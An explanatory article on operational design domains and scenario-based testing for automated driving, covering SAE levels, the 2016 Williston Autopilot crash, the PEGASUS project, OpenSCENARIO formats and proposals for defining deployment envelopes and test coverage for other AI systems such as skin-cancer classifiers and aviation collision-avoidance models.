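# Operational design domains and scenario-based testing as limits on AI deployment

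## What is an operational design domain?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work, including the types of road, weather, times of day and speeds. Manufacturers use it to state what a system can do, and test engineers use it to choose which situations to test. Some researchers have since proposed declaring similar limits for AI systems outside driving.

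The term "operational design domain" exists because the claim that a car drives itself means nothing until someone states the conditions under which it does so. Airport people movers have run without drivers for decades, on a fixed course behind barriers that keep everything else out. They rank higher on the usual scale of driving automation than a car that steers itself on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, while a person stands ready to take over. Yet the car is much harder to build, because its domain is so much less orderly. This comparison comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), which supplies the field's standard vocabulary and is known to engineers as J3016.

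### The definition and the levels

In that 2018 edition, SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or a feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These include "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" and "the requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics". SAE International published a newer edition in April 2021. It is technically equivalent to ISO/SAE PAS 22736, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a specification issued jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A standards catalogue lists that specification as due for revision.

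Most of J3016 concerns who performs which parts of driving. The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving: steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It doesn't include choosing the destination or route. An automated driving system (ADS) performs this entire task while engaged.

When something breaks or the vehicle leaves its ODD, a person or the system must respond. This response is called the fallback. A person may take the wheel and keep driving. Otherwise, the fallback ends in a minimal risk condition, which the 2021 edition describes as "a stable, stopped condition" that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. This can mean stopping in the lane, parking on the shoulder, or returning to the depot.

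The levels follow from this division of work. At Level 0 the driver does everything. A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed and a Level 2 feature handles both, but with either, the driver watches the road and supervises. From Level 3 upward the system is an ADS. At Level 3 a person must stay ready to take over on request, while at Level 4 the system performs its own fallback. Level 5 is Level 4 without the restriction to an ODD.

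A buyer or regulator can't learn much from the automation level alone, because a Level 4 feature might park a car in a garage or drive it at speed down a freeway. SAE International treats the level and the domain as independent and calls the pair a "usage specification", for instance Level 4 automation in designated urban centres.

### One domain, many variables

Take one of J3016's own examples, a driverless vehicle designed to work only within a military base, only in daylight, and at no more than 25 mph. Its ODD is a conjunction:

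inside the ODD = (position within the base) AND (daylight) AND (speed ≤ 25 mph)

The vehicle is inside its operational design domain when it drives on the base at noon at 20 mph. It is outside that domain at the same spot and speed an hour after dark, or at noon on the public road beyond the gate. It might drive well enough on that road, but its makers did not design it to, and their tests need not have covered it.

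According to SAE International, a feature has one ODD, however many variables define it, and works as designed only when every variable meets its criterion. Place, light and speed are therefore variables of the same ODD here. A car can still have several ODDs because it can carry several features. The same hardware might provide cruise control at Level 1, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and valet parking at Level 4, each with its own ODD.

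The limit on one variable may also depend on another. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the standard for specifying ODDs (ISO 34503), gives the example of a system with a maximum speed of 70 km/h when it is dry and 40 km/h when it rains. At 60 km/h, that system is inside its domain in dry weather but outside it in rain, which separate limits on speed and rain could not express.

### When a domain is a real limit

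An operational design domain (ODD) limits what a system does on the road only if the manufacturer has declared the conditions and the system can detect whether they hold, engages only while they hold, and has a fallback for when they no longer do. A declaration in an owner's manual does not by itself prevent the system from operating outside those conditions.

*A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios* (Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka, 2018), written for the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), holds that an ADS should be able to identify whether it is inside its ODD. ISO adds that the system has to forecast an approaching boundary early enough to move to a minimal risk condition, ask a person to take over, or continue in a degraded mode. ISO also wants tests to cover attempts to switch the system on outside its ODD,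 which the system should refuse.

The levels differ sharply here. The table follows the roles that SAE International assigns in the 2018 edition.

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declares the conditions | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |
| Judges whether they hold | Driver | System | System |
| Keeps the feature off outside them | Driver | System | System |
| Responds on exit | Driver, who has been supervising throughout | A person, after a request from the system | System, if nobody takes over |

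At Level 2, then, the ODD can be only advice. A manufacturer can build the check into a Level 2 feature, but doing so doesn't change the feature's level.

At Level 3, the system does the checking, but a person remains the fallback. The system warns the person and keeps driving for at least several seconds. SAE International counts the person as the fallback even if they have improperly fallen asleep, because levels describe the role a design assigns, not how well anyone fills it. In that case, some Level 3 cars would stop in their lane and switch on the hazard lights, a feature J3016 treats as optional. The weak point of a Level 3 domain is therefore its exit, where the system relies on a person who has had nothing to do for a while.

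A Level 4 system has to manage the exit from its ODD itself. The 2021 edition notes that it may operate outside the ODD for a time while it does so, as it must if rain starts before it can reach a lay-by. Its makers therefore have to ensure that it can at least stop safely outside the ODD.

SAE International describes J3016 as a taxonomy that "imposes no requirements". A feature that sometimes relies on a remote person for its fallback is not Level 4, but J3016 gives no basis for calling it unsafe. The manufacturer sets both the ODD and the level. The level expresses what the designers intended, and SAE International concedes that no complete set of tests could verify it. An ODD declared under J3016 is therefore a claim that needs separate evidence.

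### Level 5 and the "unlimited" domain

Level 5 has an unlimited ODD, but "unlimited" is defined relative to a human driver. In the 2018 edition, a Level 5 system can operate under all road conditions that a driver could manage within its region of the world, with no restriction by design on weather, time of day or location. In a white-out, on a flooded road or on glare ice, it may pull over and wait, as a sensible person would. A system able to drive on every road in the United States remains Level 5 even if its maker confines it to that country, provided that the reason is legal or commercial rather than a lack of ability.

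Thorn and colleagues, working from the 2016 edition, recorded a dispute over whether "unlimited" should include white-out snow. The 2018 revision resolved it, but the broader reading persists in ISO's description of the Level 5 domain as one in which "operation is possible everywhere".

### Writing the conditions down

J3016 gives examples of ODDs but little detail about what an ODD should list. The National Society of Professional Engineers complained that J3016's domains were too broad and left out the many subdomains, such as toll roads, that a car may enter and leave on one journey. Researchers in California had earlier run into a similar problem when they tried to sort places into rural, urban and freeway, and the categories proved too coarse to use.

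Thorn and colleagues reviewed more than 50 sources, from technical papers to manufacturers' promotional videos, and found many elements of ODDs but no scheme for classifying them. They proposed one with six top-level categories.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Physical infrastructure | Road types, surfaces, edges, curves and hills |
| Operational constraints | Speed limits, density of traffic |
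| Objects | Signs, other road users, animals, debris |
| Connectivity | Links to other vehicles, to traffic signals, to a remote operations centre |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, fog and dust, light, ice or water on the road |
| Zones | Geofenced areas, school zones, roadworks, tunnels without satellite signal |

Each category has subcategories, and the full list can serve as a checklist. For a hypothetical Level 3 traffic-jam feature, the team included divided highways and managed lanes, such as car-pool lanes, and excluded undivided highways, city streets and ramps. Zones have their own category because the usual markings and signals may not apply there. At roadworks, for example, cones may replace the painted lines, and a worker's hand signal may override a traffic light.

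ISO 34503 came five years later and has the more practical purpose of giving everyone involved one format for stating an ODD. A manufacturer can use it to describe a Level 3 or Level 4 system, and a city council can use it to specify the service it wants to buy. The standard uses only three categories: scenery (whatever stays in place), environmental conditions (which include connectivity), and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). Under its rules of interpretation, a broad attribute includes everything beneath it, so a manufacturer that lists "rainfall" without qualification includes heavy rain as well as drizzle in its ODD.

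Rain also shows how hard it can be to define an ODD's boundaries. A road either has a central divider or it does not, but Thorn and colleagues point out that rain, light and fog vary continuously and may be difficult to quantify. They found that developers had tried some features in light rain and others in heavy rain, and called for further work on objective measures for such differences. ISO requires an objective measure. Its standard defines light rain as less than 2.5 mm per hour, and if a system can handle only light rain, its ODD should state that limit. A boundary can also include a duration, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain.

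A numeric threshold can define a term such as "moderate rain", but the car must still estimate the rainfall from its own sensors while moving. ISO 34503 explicitly excludes requirements for monitoring the attributes it defines. The effect of rain also depends on other conditions. A camera that works in moderate rain at noon may not work in the same rain at night against oncoming headlights, so a single rain threshold can be too strict for daytime or too lax for night.

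ISO also accepts that no ODD definition will in practice cover everything that occurs where a system is deployed, so it wants both an objective boundary and a fallback.

### The Williston crash

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S struck a semitrailer that was turning left across a highway near Williston, Florida. The car passed underneath, the impact sheared off its roof, and its driver died. He had been using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, which included adaptive cruise control and automatic steering within the lane. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

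Tesla had declared a domain in its owner's manual, which restricted the steering function to use "only on highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver" and elsewhere specified roads with entry and exit ramps. The restriction mattered because Autopilot was not designed to detect crossing traffic, which such roads do not have. Neither of the main roads on the driver's route that day was limited-access, and Autopilot did not detect the truck.

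The car did enforce some conditions. Autopilot would not engage unless the driver had fastened the seat belt, and it issued warnings when it sensed no hands on the wheel. It also capped the car's speed according to the type of road. On a state road without a central divider, which Tesla's software classed as "non-preferred", it held the car to 5 mph above the speed limit. On the highway where the crash happened, which was classed as "preferred", it would have allowed 90 mph. But the system left the driver to decide whether to engage Autopilot. He had it on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and in that time the car registered his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds.

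The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the design let the car driver disengage from driving for long stretches and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. An enforced ODD might have kept Autopilot off that road, but it would not have made the truck driver yield.

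NHTSA's policy at the time applied ODDs mainly to Levels 3 to 5. The board argued that Level 2 systems need them just as much because they have more limitations. It concluded that the risk of misuse would remain until systems restricted themselves to the conditions they were built for. It recommended that six manufacturers, including Tesla, add safeguards to limit use to those conditions, and that NHTSA develop a method to verify that they had done so.

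What followed fell short of that. Tesla had already changed its software in September 2016, so that the type of road affected how soon the car warned a driver whose hands were off the wheel. After three warnings, the software now locked the steering function for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. But the board observed that a driver could still engage Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. NHTSA had closed its own investigation in January 2017 after finding no defect in the design of the crash-avoidance systems (NHTSA, *Automatic vehicle control systems*, 2017). The board later repeated its recommendation about a verification method, which NHTSA's reply of June 2020 describes as "reiterated" (NHTSA, 2020). A year later, the board attached to its comments to NHTSA a list of recommendations on automated vehicles that still required action from NHTSA, its parent department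 and others (NTSB, 2021).

### What regulators ask for

Official texts range from encouraging developers to define an ODD to requiring something close to the four conditions above. US federal guidance, as Thorn and colleagues quote it, "encouraged" developers to define and document an ODD for each ADS they put on public roads. Under much stricter draft rules in California from 2017, a manufacturer would have had to name the ODD in its application, certify that its vehicles were incapable of operating autonomously outside it, and identify common conditions, such as snow, fog or black ice, in which the vehicles could not drive themselves reliably. These rules would have made enforcement, which was missing at Williston, part of the permit.

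A working group at the United Nations, where governments negotiate common vehicle regulations, has been developing methods to validate automated driving. According to its terms of reference, which appear in a paper on scenarios from the French transport ministry, DGITM (2022), vehicles should be able to detect and respond to the objects and events "that they can reasonably be expected to encounter" within their ODD. The group's methods for assessing this combine audits, simulation, test tracks and driving on real roads. The terms set an aim for assessment methods rather than a rule for vehicles. Meeting that aim requires an account of what can happen inside the domain, which a list of roads and rainfall rates doesn't supply.

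## How does scenario-based testing check a driving system within its domain?

Scenario-based testing puts a driving system through situations from its operational design domain (ODD), one at a time, and compares its behaviour in each with what engineers expect. An alternative is to drive the car a very long distance and count the crashes.

### Why test mileage fails

Human drivers on German motorways cover about 614 million km per fatal accident. Steininger (2019) uses this figure in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* to calculate how far an automated car would have to drive to show that it is safe.

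The simplest version of the calculation assumes that the car has no fatal accident during the test. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate *r* per km, the chance of covering a distance *d* without one is e^(−*rd*). To rule out the rate *r* with 95% confidence, that chance has to fall to 5%, which gives

*d* = −ln(0.05) / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*

With one accident per 614 million km, *d* is about 1.84 billion km. A car that drove this far without a fatal accident would have shown that it is at least as safe as human drivers. To show that its accident rate is at most half of theirs, it would have to drive 3.68 billion km.

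Steininger's own figure for testing whether a car halves the human risk is 6.14 billion km. This is longer than the 3.68 billion km test because it allows for some fatal accidents, while the shorter test allows none. A car with exactly half the human rate would have three fatal accidents on average in 3.68 billion km and only a 5% chance of having none, so it would almost always fail the shorter test. Over 6.14 billion km, human drivers would have ten fatal accidents on average, and a car twice as safe would have five. If the car has five or fewer, engineers can be roughly 95% confident that it is safer than human drivers, and a car that really is twice as safe has at least an even chance of passing. However, passing supports only the claim that the car is safer than human drivers, not the stronger claim that it halves their risk.

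Nobody can drive that far before a launch. A hundred cars running day and night at 100 km/h would need about 70 years, and a substantial change to the software could require restarting the test. The rarer accidents are among human drivers, the longer the test has to be.

### The PEGASUS project

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, propose varying driving situations deliberately instead of waiting for them to occur. The German car industry tried to turn this idea into a procedure through PEGASUS, a project that ran from January 2016 to June 2019 with 17 partners, including Audi, BMW, Daimler, Opel, Volkswagen and Bosch. The project's presentation of its method lists a budget of about 34.5 million euros, of which 16.3 million came from subsidies.

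The partners used one example, a Level 3 "highway chauffeur", which relies on a person to take over on request. Its ODD covered motorways and similar roads with lane markings, at speeds up to 130 km/h. The function could follow stop-and-go traffic, change lanes and brake in an emergency within this domain. The ODD excluded roadworks, motorway entrances and exits, and extreme weather.

The method begins by setting requirements for how safe the car has to be. Steininger requires the manufacturer to follow the industry's safety standards, which cover both malfunctioning electronics and hazards that arise when everything works as designed. Steininger also requires that the car be expected to achieve a positive balance of risk compared with human drivers, a condition that a German government ethics commission set in 2017.

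How positive the balance should be remains open. Steininger's mileage figure is based on a target of half the human risk. In *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving*, a paper from the same project, Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2019) would accept a risk to the car's users of up to 2.15 deaths per billion km, which is more than the rate of about 1.6 fatal accidents per billion km for human drivers on German motorways. They reason that users choose the technology and benefit from it.

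### One cut-in at three levels of detail

Menzel and colleagues distinguish three ways of describing a scenario, which suit different stages of development. This table uses the example of a car that cuts in ahead of the automated one, with illustrative ranges.

| Level | The cut-in |
|---|---|
| Functional scenario: words | On a two-lane motorway, a car overtakes the automated car and moves into its lane |
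| Logical scenario: parameter ranges | Automated car's speed 80–130 km/h; other car's speed as it moves over 60–150 km/h; gap between them 5–50 m |
| Concrete scenario: exact values | 100 km/h; 110 km/h; 20 m |

Experts can discuss the functional scenario when they look for hazards. The logical scenario gives the system's designers measurable values and can also record how likely each one is. Only the concrete scenario can be run in a simulator or on a test track. To make it a test case, engineers add the behaviour they expect, for instance that the automated car avoids a collision and restores a safe gap.

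Small changes in the values greatly affect how the automated car must respond. At 110 km/h, the other car pulls away and the automated car hardly needs to react. If the other car instead brakes to 80 km/h as it moves over, the 20 m gap closes in 3.6 seconds unless either car changes speed or lane. Both are concrete versions of the same logical scenario, which has infinitely many more because its ranges are continuous.

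### From recordings to a safety argument

PEGASUS collects scenarios from test drives, studies of everyday driving, accident data, driving simulators and computer simulation. It also uses what engineers can derive from traffic law and technical standards. The project converts the recordings to a common format, uses metrics to sort them into logical scenarios, and stores these in a database with their parameter ranges. A few thousand recorded cut-ins, for example, can become one logical scenario.

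A layered model keeps the scenario descriptions consistent. The project's slides list five layers, while Synopsys, which sells testing software, lists six in the PEGASUS method, starting with the shape of the road and the traffic infrastructure. Layers let engineers keep the cut-in the same and change its surroundings, for example by narrowing the lane or adding a bend or rain.

Engineers then add pass criteria and divide the tests among three settings.

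| Setting | What runs there | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | All logical scenarios, with automatic variation of the parameters | Finding crashes, and the values at which they begin |
| Test track | Selected concrete scenarios, including critical ones from simulation | Checking the complete vehicle |
| Public road | Drives with guidelines on route, weather and time, but no fixed scenarios | Meeting surprises, which go back into the database |

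Simulation can map which combinations of speed and gap end in a collision during the cut-in. Engineers can then test some of the combinations near the boundary between collision and no collision on a track. PEGASUS staged cut-ins on three lanes of a test track, using either a self-driving "traffic simulation vehicle" with a safety driver on board or a soft target that the test car could hit without damage.

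The project rated each test case in four stages. A case can fail some stages and still pass overall, as in one of Steininger's examples, which fails the first two. The final step is a safety argument, which connects the results to safety goals and those goals to public acceptance. A result counts as evidence only if engineers can trace it back to a goal.

### Checking the simulator against the road

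Most of this testing is done in simulation, so the safety argument would fail if the car performed better in the simulator than it would on the road. In *Verification*, Groh, Wagner and colleagues argue that nobody can validate a simulator as a whole, and they check it scenario by scenario instead.

The team first drives the real car, recording its sensor data and using precise satellite positioning to record where the vehicles actually were. They then rebuild the scenario in the simulator from these recordings. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths exactly, but after the start, the test car is controlled by the same driving software that ran in the real car and can depart from its recorded path. The team then compares the two runs, mainly on measures of risk such as the time left before a collision.

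This comparison revealed objects that the sensors had falsely detected and others that they had missed. It also showed that the simulation was easier than real driving. When the team rebuilt a scenario from the true positions, the software received perfect information and performed better than it had on the road. Rebuilding from the car's own sensor data didn't fully solve this, because turning the data into a consistent scenario corrected some of the sensor errors. In a cut-in, the simulated car might therefore detect the other vehicle sooner than a real one would.

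If a scenario passes the comparison, the team counts simulated variations of it towards the total volume of testing. How far the variations can differ from the original is a matter of judgement. For example, good agreement on a 20 m cut-in in dry weather is weak evidence about a 5 m cut-in in rain.

The PEGASUS project produced a method for assessing Level 3 functions and an example set of tools. It did not prove that a car with these functions meets its safety requirements, and Steininger says that valid statistical proof is impossible before the car is on the market. In *PEGASUS*, Bosch's final report on the project, Speh, Brade and colleagues (2019) sorted the limitations of the scenario approach into "assumption coverage", "unfounded evidence" and "unused evidence".

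Two successor projects moved on to city traffic and Levels 4 and 5. One of them, VV-Methods, had 23 partners and ran until June 2023. Its position paper, VVM (2023), sets out to argue that the scenarios cover both the ODD and the operational domain, meaning the conditions in which the car actually drives.

### Sharing scenarios between laboratories

Seventeen partners can share a cut-in scenario only if their simulators can read the same file. OpenSCENARIO grew out of this need. According to *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen et al., 2025), the simulation company VIRES promoted it within PEGASUS and a related project. It then passed to ASAM, an association that publishes standards for vehicle development and testing and now maintains two OpenSCENARIO standards.

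OpenSCENARIO XML is for precise, predictable scenarios. ASAM (2026) released the current version, 1.4.0, on 19 May 2026. Each file contains a storyboard, which is divided into stories and acts. Within these, an event consists of a trigger and one or more actions. When the trigger's condition becomes true, a vehicle changes speed, changes lane or follows a path. ASAM's *Cut-in* example uses the values of the concrete scenario above and adds a third car.

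| Part of the file | Content |
|---|---|
| Starting state | The automated car is in the right lane at 100 km/h. A second car is 84 m ahead at the same speed. The overtaking car is 100 m behind in the left lane, at 110 km/h. |
| Trigger | The overtaking car is 20 m past the automated car |
| Action | The overtaking car follows a set path into the right lane |

With a speed difference of 10 km/h, the overtaking car needs about 43 seconds to gain the 120 m. The trigger depends on distance rather than time, so the cut-in still begins at 20 m even if the automated car slows down first.

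A second file with parameter distributions turns this into a logical scenario. Neurohr and colleagues point out that the definition by Menzel and colleagues allows for relations between parameters, such as requiring the overtaking car to be faster, but the standard did not adopt them. If a tool draws 120 km/h for the automated car and 90 km/h for the other, the overtaking never happens, so the run does not test the intended scenario.

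OpenSCENARIO DSL, a programming language for large-scale testing, can describe a whole class of cut-ins at once. ASAM (2026) released version 2.2.0 on 19 March 2026. In ASAM's *Writing reusable scenarios*, the cut-in has three phases: the other car starts behind the automated one in an adjacent lane, gets ahead of it, and changes lane in front of it. The description gives no speeds, distances or location. Users add constraints later, such as a speed between 40 and 60 km/h, and software finds starting conditions that satisfy them. Neurohr and colleagues call this an abstract scenario and place it between functional and logical scenarios. An abstract scenario states what must be true of the traffic instead of scripting each vehicle. Users can also set coverage goals to measure which speeds or gaps their tests have covered.

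ODDs also have a format, OpenODD 1.0.0, which ASAM (2025) released on 3 April 2025. It expresses an ODD as rules that include or exclude conditions, which users can write in a spreadsheet, in YAML (a data format) or in OpenSCENARIO DSL. In an earlier concept paper, ASAM said the format should define the boundaries of what to test and help testers cover the domain up to its borders. For the highway chauffeur, software could use such a file to discard cut-ins at roadworks and request more cut-ins near 130 km/h. However, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, the Volkswagen engineer Andreas Richter said at a 2026 ASAM seminar that companies were not always clear about terms such as "ODD", "service area" and "scenarios".

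Shared formats let users exchange tests, within limits. ASAM accepts that the same XML file may give different results on different simulators. In its overview of the two standards, it also warns that the more abstract a scenario is, the less certain it is that another user will reproduce the same tests. Even perfect exchange would not ensure that the tests are sufficient. For example, two laboratories could exchange a thousand cut-in scenarios and never test one in which the other car brakes.

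### How much of the risk the tests reach

In one logical scenario from Steininger's slides, an automated car approaches a traffic jam in summer rain. The scenario has ten parameters, from lane width to raindrop size. Combining ten values of each would give 10^10 concrete scenarios. If each took ten seconds of computing, 10,000 computers would need about four months to run them all, and the car might still fail at values between those tested.

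Most of those combinations don't deserve equal attention, because some are common and others hardly ever occur. Junietz and colleagues use the standard definition of risk as frequency times severity. Applied to scenarios, and counting only fatal accidents, it becomes:

fatal accidents per km = Σ (exposure to scenario *i* × chance of a fatal accident in scenario *i*) + accidents per km in scenarios nobody listed

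Exposure here means how often a scenario occurs per km. Suppose that close cut-ins happen once every 100 km, and that the makers allow them to cause a tenth as many fatal accidents per km as human drivers have from all causes. The limit is then one fatal cut-in accident per 6.14 billion km, or one in about 61 million cut-ins. By the zero-accident formula, engineers would need some 184 million simulated cut-ins without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that the car meets this limit. They would also have to draw the cut-ins at random, in the proportions found on real roads. Computers can run that many simulations, but the result would depend on how accurate the simulator is and how well the proportions are known.

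Engineers can run far fewer tests by grouping values that should have the same effect, testing at the edges of each range, or making sure that every pair of values occurs together at least once. For ten parameters with ten values each, a few hundred tests can cover all the pairs. But these tests may miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, and Menzel and colleagues object that this kind of sampling provides no way to determine what coverage would be meaningful.

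Engineers can also search for critical cases. Software starts with runs that came close to a crash and adjusts their parameters to make them more dangerous. This finds failures much faster than random sampling, but the failures are no longer typical of the road, so engineers have to account for how often such situations occur before they can estimate risk. Some of the crashes will also be ones that no driver could have avoided, such as when a car cuts in 2 m ahead and brakes fully. Speh and colleagues therefore assessed causation by examining how the automated car's own behaviour was related to the critical situation. If a search finds no failures, there may still be some in scenarios it didn't cover.

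Neither sampling nor searching reduces the last term of the formula. A cut-in scenario with three parameters cannot represent a trailer carrying a car that faces backwards, however much speed and gap vary. Researchers, including Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein (2024) in *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts*, are working on how to argue that a set of scenarios is complete. Junietz and colleagues doubt that testing can be complete, because an uncontrolled environment may always contain situations that the testers were not aware of, and these "unknown unknowns" cannot be tested.

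They propose that manufacturers sell few cars at first, keep recording accidents and near misses after release, and update the software when they find a flaw. They cite aviation as a precedent, where each new generation of airliners began with a higher rate of fatal accidents than the existing fleet but had the lowest rate after five to ten years. They add that delaying automated cars could cause deaths if the cars would have improved with use.

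The two parts of this proposal conflict, because a smaller fleet takes longer to meet rare scenarios. Junietz and colleagues assume that a car covers 4,000 km of German motorway a year. At that rate, a cautious release of 100,000 cars would take two and a half years, on average, to meet an unlisted scenario that kills once per billion km. A million cars would meet it in about three months and complete Steininger's 6.14 billion km in a year and a half. But ten times as many cars would be on the road before anyone knew of the flaw. Near misses should turn up sooner than deaths, if the cars recognise and record them.

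## How could a deployment envelope be defined for other AI systems?

A deployment envelope is the set of declared limits within which people may use an AI system. It is the counterpart of an operational design domain (ODD) for systems outside driving. Engineers can describe a car's domain with road types, speeds and millimetres of rain. A program that looks for cancer in photographs of skin needs other variables, and its makers first have to work out which ones matter.

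### Categories for a risk assessment

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) adapts the ODD to other AI systems. It proposes five categories that could describe the use of any AI system, in place of the six that Thorn and colleagues drew up for driving.

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field in which people use the system | Health, law, finance |
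| Users and agents | People who build, use or supervise the system, or whom it affects | End users, people whose data trained the model, human reviewers |
| Vector | The part of the system through which harm can arise | Sensors, training data, source code, user interface |
| Protected characteristics | Groups that may suffer more harm than others | Race, disability, language |
| Assets | What an organisation could lose | Data, computing power, money |

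An assessor starts with one application and decides which part of the system to examine, such as its design or maintenance. A general-purpose model needs a separate assessment for each intended application. The assessor then combines entries from the categories and considers which hazards (conditions that can lead to harm) each combination could produce. This is a lot of work because, even for a single application, the main entries in the other four categories combine in more than 6,000 ways.

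Each hazard's rating combines a number for severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), with a letter for frequency, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Khlaaf took this scheme from a US military safety standard and extended the severity levels to include harms such as discrimination and radicalisation.

One entry in the paper concerns a neural network that classifies skin cancer. The application is human health, the person concerned is the end user, the vector is the training data, the protected characteristic is race and the asset is data. The resulting hazard is that the training images don't properly represent some groups. Using the classifier on non-white skin triggers the hazard, and the classifier may then miss a cancer or call it benign. Khlaaf rates this 2B, meaning critical and probable. The assessor would next propose a remedy, such as adding images of darker skin, and rate the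 hazard again.

Both parts of the rating are open to dispute. Khlaaf's scale puts death in category 1, and a missed skin cancer can kill, so another assessor might choose 1B. The likelihood rating, B, is not based on data, because Khlaaf treats estimating likelihood as outside the paper's scope. Khlaaf considers it an open problem, since a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

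The taxonomy organises a risk assessment, whereas a driving ODD states conditions that a system can check. The entry "race" prompts the assessor to look for unequal error rates, while a car can measure whether rainfall is below 2.5 mm per hour before automated driving engages. To turn the skin-cancer entry into such a condition, the makers would have to specify which skin tones they had tested, measure the tone in each photograph and have the software reject photographs of any other tone. That would prevent many wrong results, but it would also deny the tool to patients whose skin tones were underrepresented in the training data.

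### Domains built from data

Aviation engineers have come closer to defining conditions that software can check, because they start from the data a machine-learning model will receive. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes how to derive a model's domain from the limits of the whole aircraft.

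Their example is a component that works during take-off, at speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet. In the example, there are too few recorded take-offs below sea level to train a model, so the model's domain starts at sea level and is smaller than the component's. For lower airfields, the component's other software has to filter the input or switch to another function.

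The team then sorts the data that the model could meet in operation.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | An ordinary point inside the domain | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | One variable at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Corner case | Several variables at their limits | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
| Outlier | A point outside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
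| Inlier | A faulty point that looks normal | The same outlier, recorded as 2,000 ft after a scaling error |
| Novelty | A point inside the domain only because the domain lacks a variable | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft, in warmer air than in the training data |

Novelty data cause the most trouble. If nobody included temperature in the domain, a monitor that checks speed and altitude finds both within limits and cannot react to the temperature. Kaakai and colleagues point out that if the monitor could detect such data, the missing variable would already be part of the domain. An envelope can also be too narrow. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so a specification that didn't account for them would exclude ordinary flights. The team ran no experiment. The categories came from an industry committee that is writing a standard, and their acceptance depends on consensus within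 the committee and eventually on regulators.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, let recorded operation draw the boundary. Each recorded condition becomes an anchor point with a kernel, a function that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. Anchors with close neighbours get wider kernels than isolated ones, which closes the gaps between neighbouring recordings without letting a stray point enlarge the domain. For a new condition *x*, the method combines the scores α₁ to αₙ from all the anchors:

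α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − αₙ(*x*))

If two anchors each give a score of 0.5 and the rest give 0, the combined score is 0.75. The condition is inside the domain if this score reaches a threshold. The team uses held-back recordings to set the threshold so that the domain wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of similar conditions, such as 10%.

They tested the method on two experimental systems that advise pilots on avoiding other aircraft, one by climbing or descending and the other by turning. The domains of both were already known, so they could check the results. More than 99% of the test points that the method accepted belonged to the domain. If it had accepted every point, that share would have been 79% for the vertical system and 74% for the horizontal one. But at the 10% threshold, the method accepted only 59% of the valid points for the vertical system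 and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recordings did not cover large parts of either domain. The 10% limit doesn't prevent such exclusions, since it applies only to conditions like the recorded ones.

A simpler method draws the smallest convex shape around all the recordings, including any empty regions between them. When the team left a region out of the vertical system's data, the convex shape wrongly accepted 54.7% of the test points there, compared with 4.2% for the kernels. Marking points in that region as forbidden reduced the kernels' figure to 0.55%, but this helps only with dangers already identified. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their domain reflects where data are dense rather than where operation is safe, so an unsafe condition that occurs in the recordings stays inside the domain.

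### Covering the domain with tests

Once a domain is defined, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects test data to cover all of it, but its guidance does not specify how to demonstrate this. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose dividing each variable into intervals and requiring at least one test for every combination that matters. They tried this on the vertical collision-avoidance system, whose domain has five variables.

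| Step | Combinations |
|---|---|
| All five variables | 55,296,000 |
| Hold the other aircraft's vertical speed fixed and ignore the previous advice | 192,000 |
| Remove encounters that they consider impossible or harmless | 76,416 |
| Covered by existing data | 2,001 (2.62%) |

The last reduction uses physics. With *t* seconds left until the aircraft are closest, the largest altitude gap that could still shrink to a near-collision is

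*h*(*t*) = min(1,500 ft, 100 ft + 53.3 ft/s × *t*)

With ten seconds left, this is about 633 feet, so nobody needs to test a gap of 1,000 feet at that moment. The team also removed encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart.

The existing data contained 1.97 million records but included very few combinations, because nobody had designed it for coverage. The method's main practical benefit is that it lists the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new tests. In a small example like this one, they could probably fill all the gaps.

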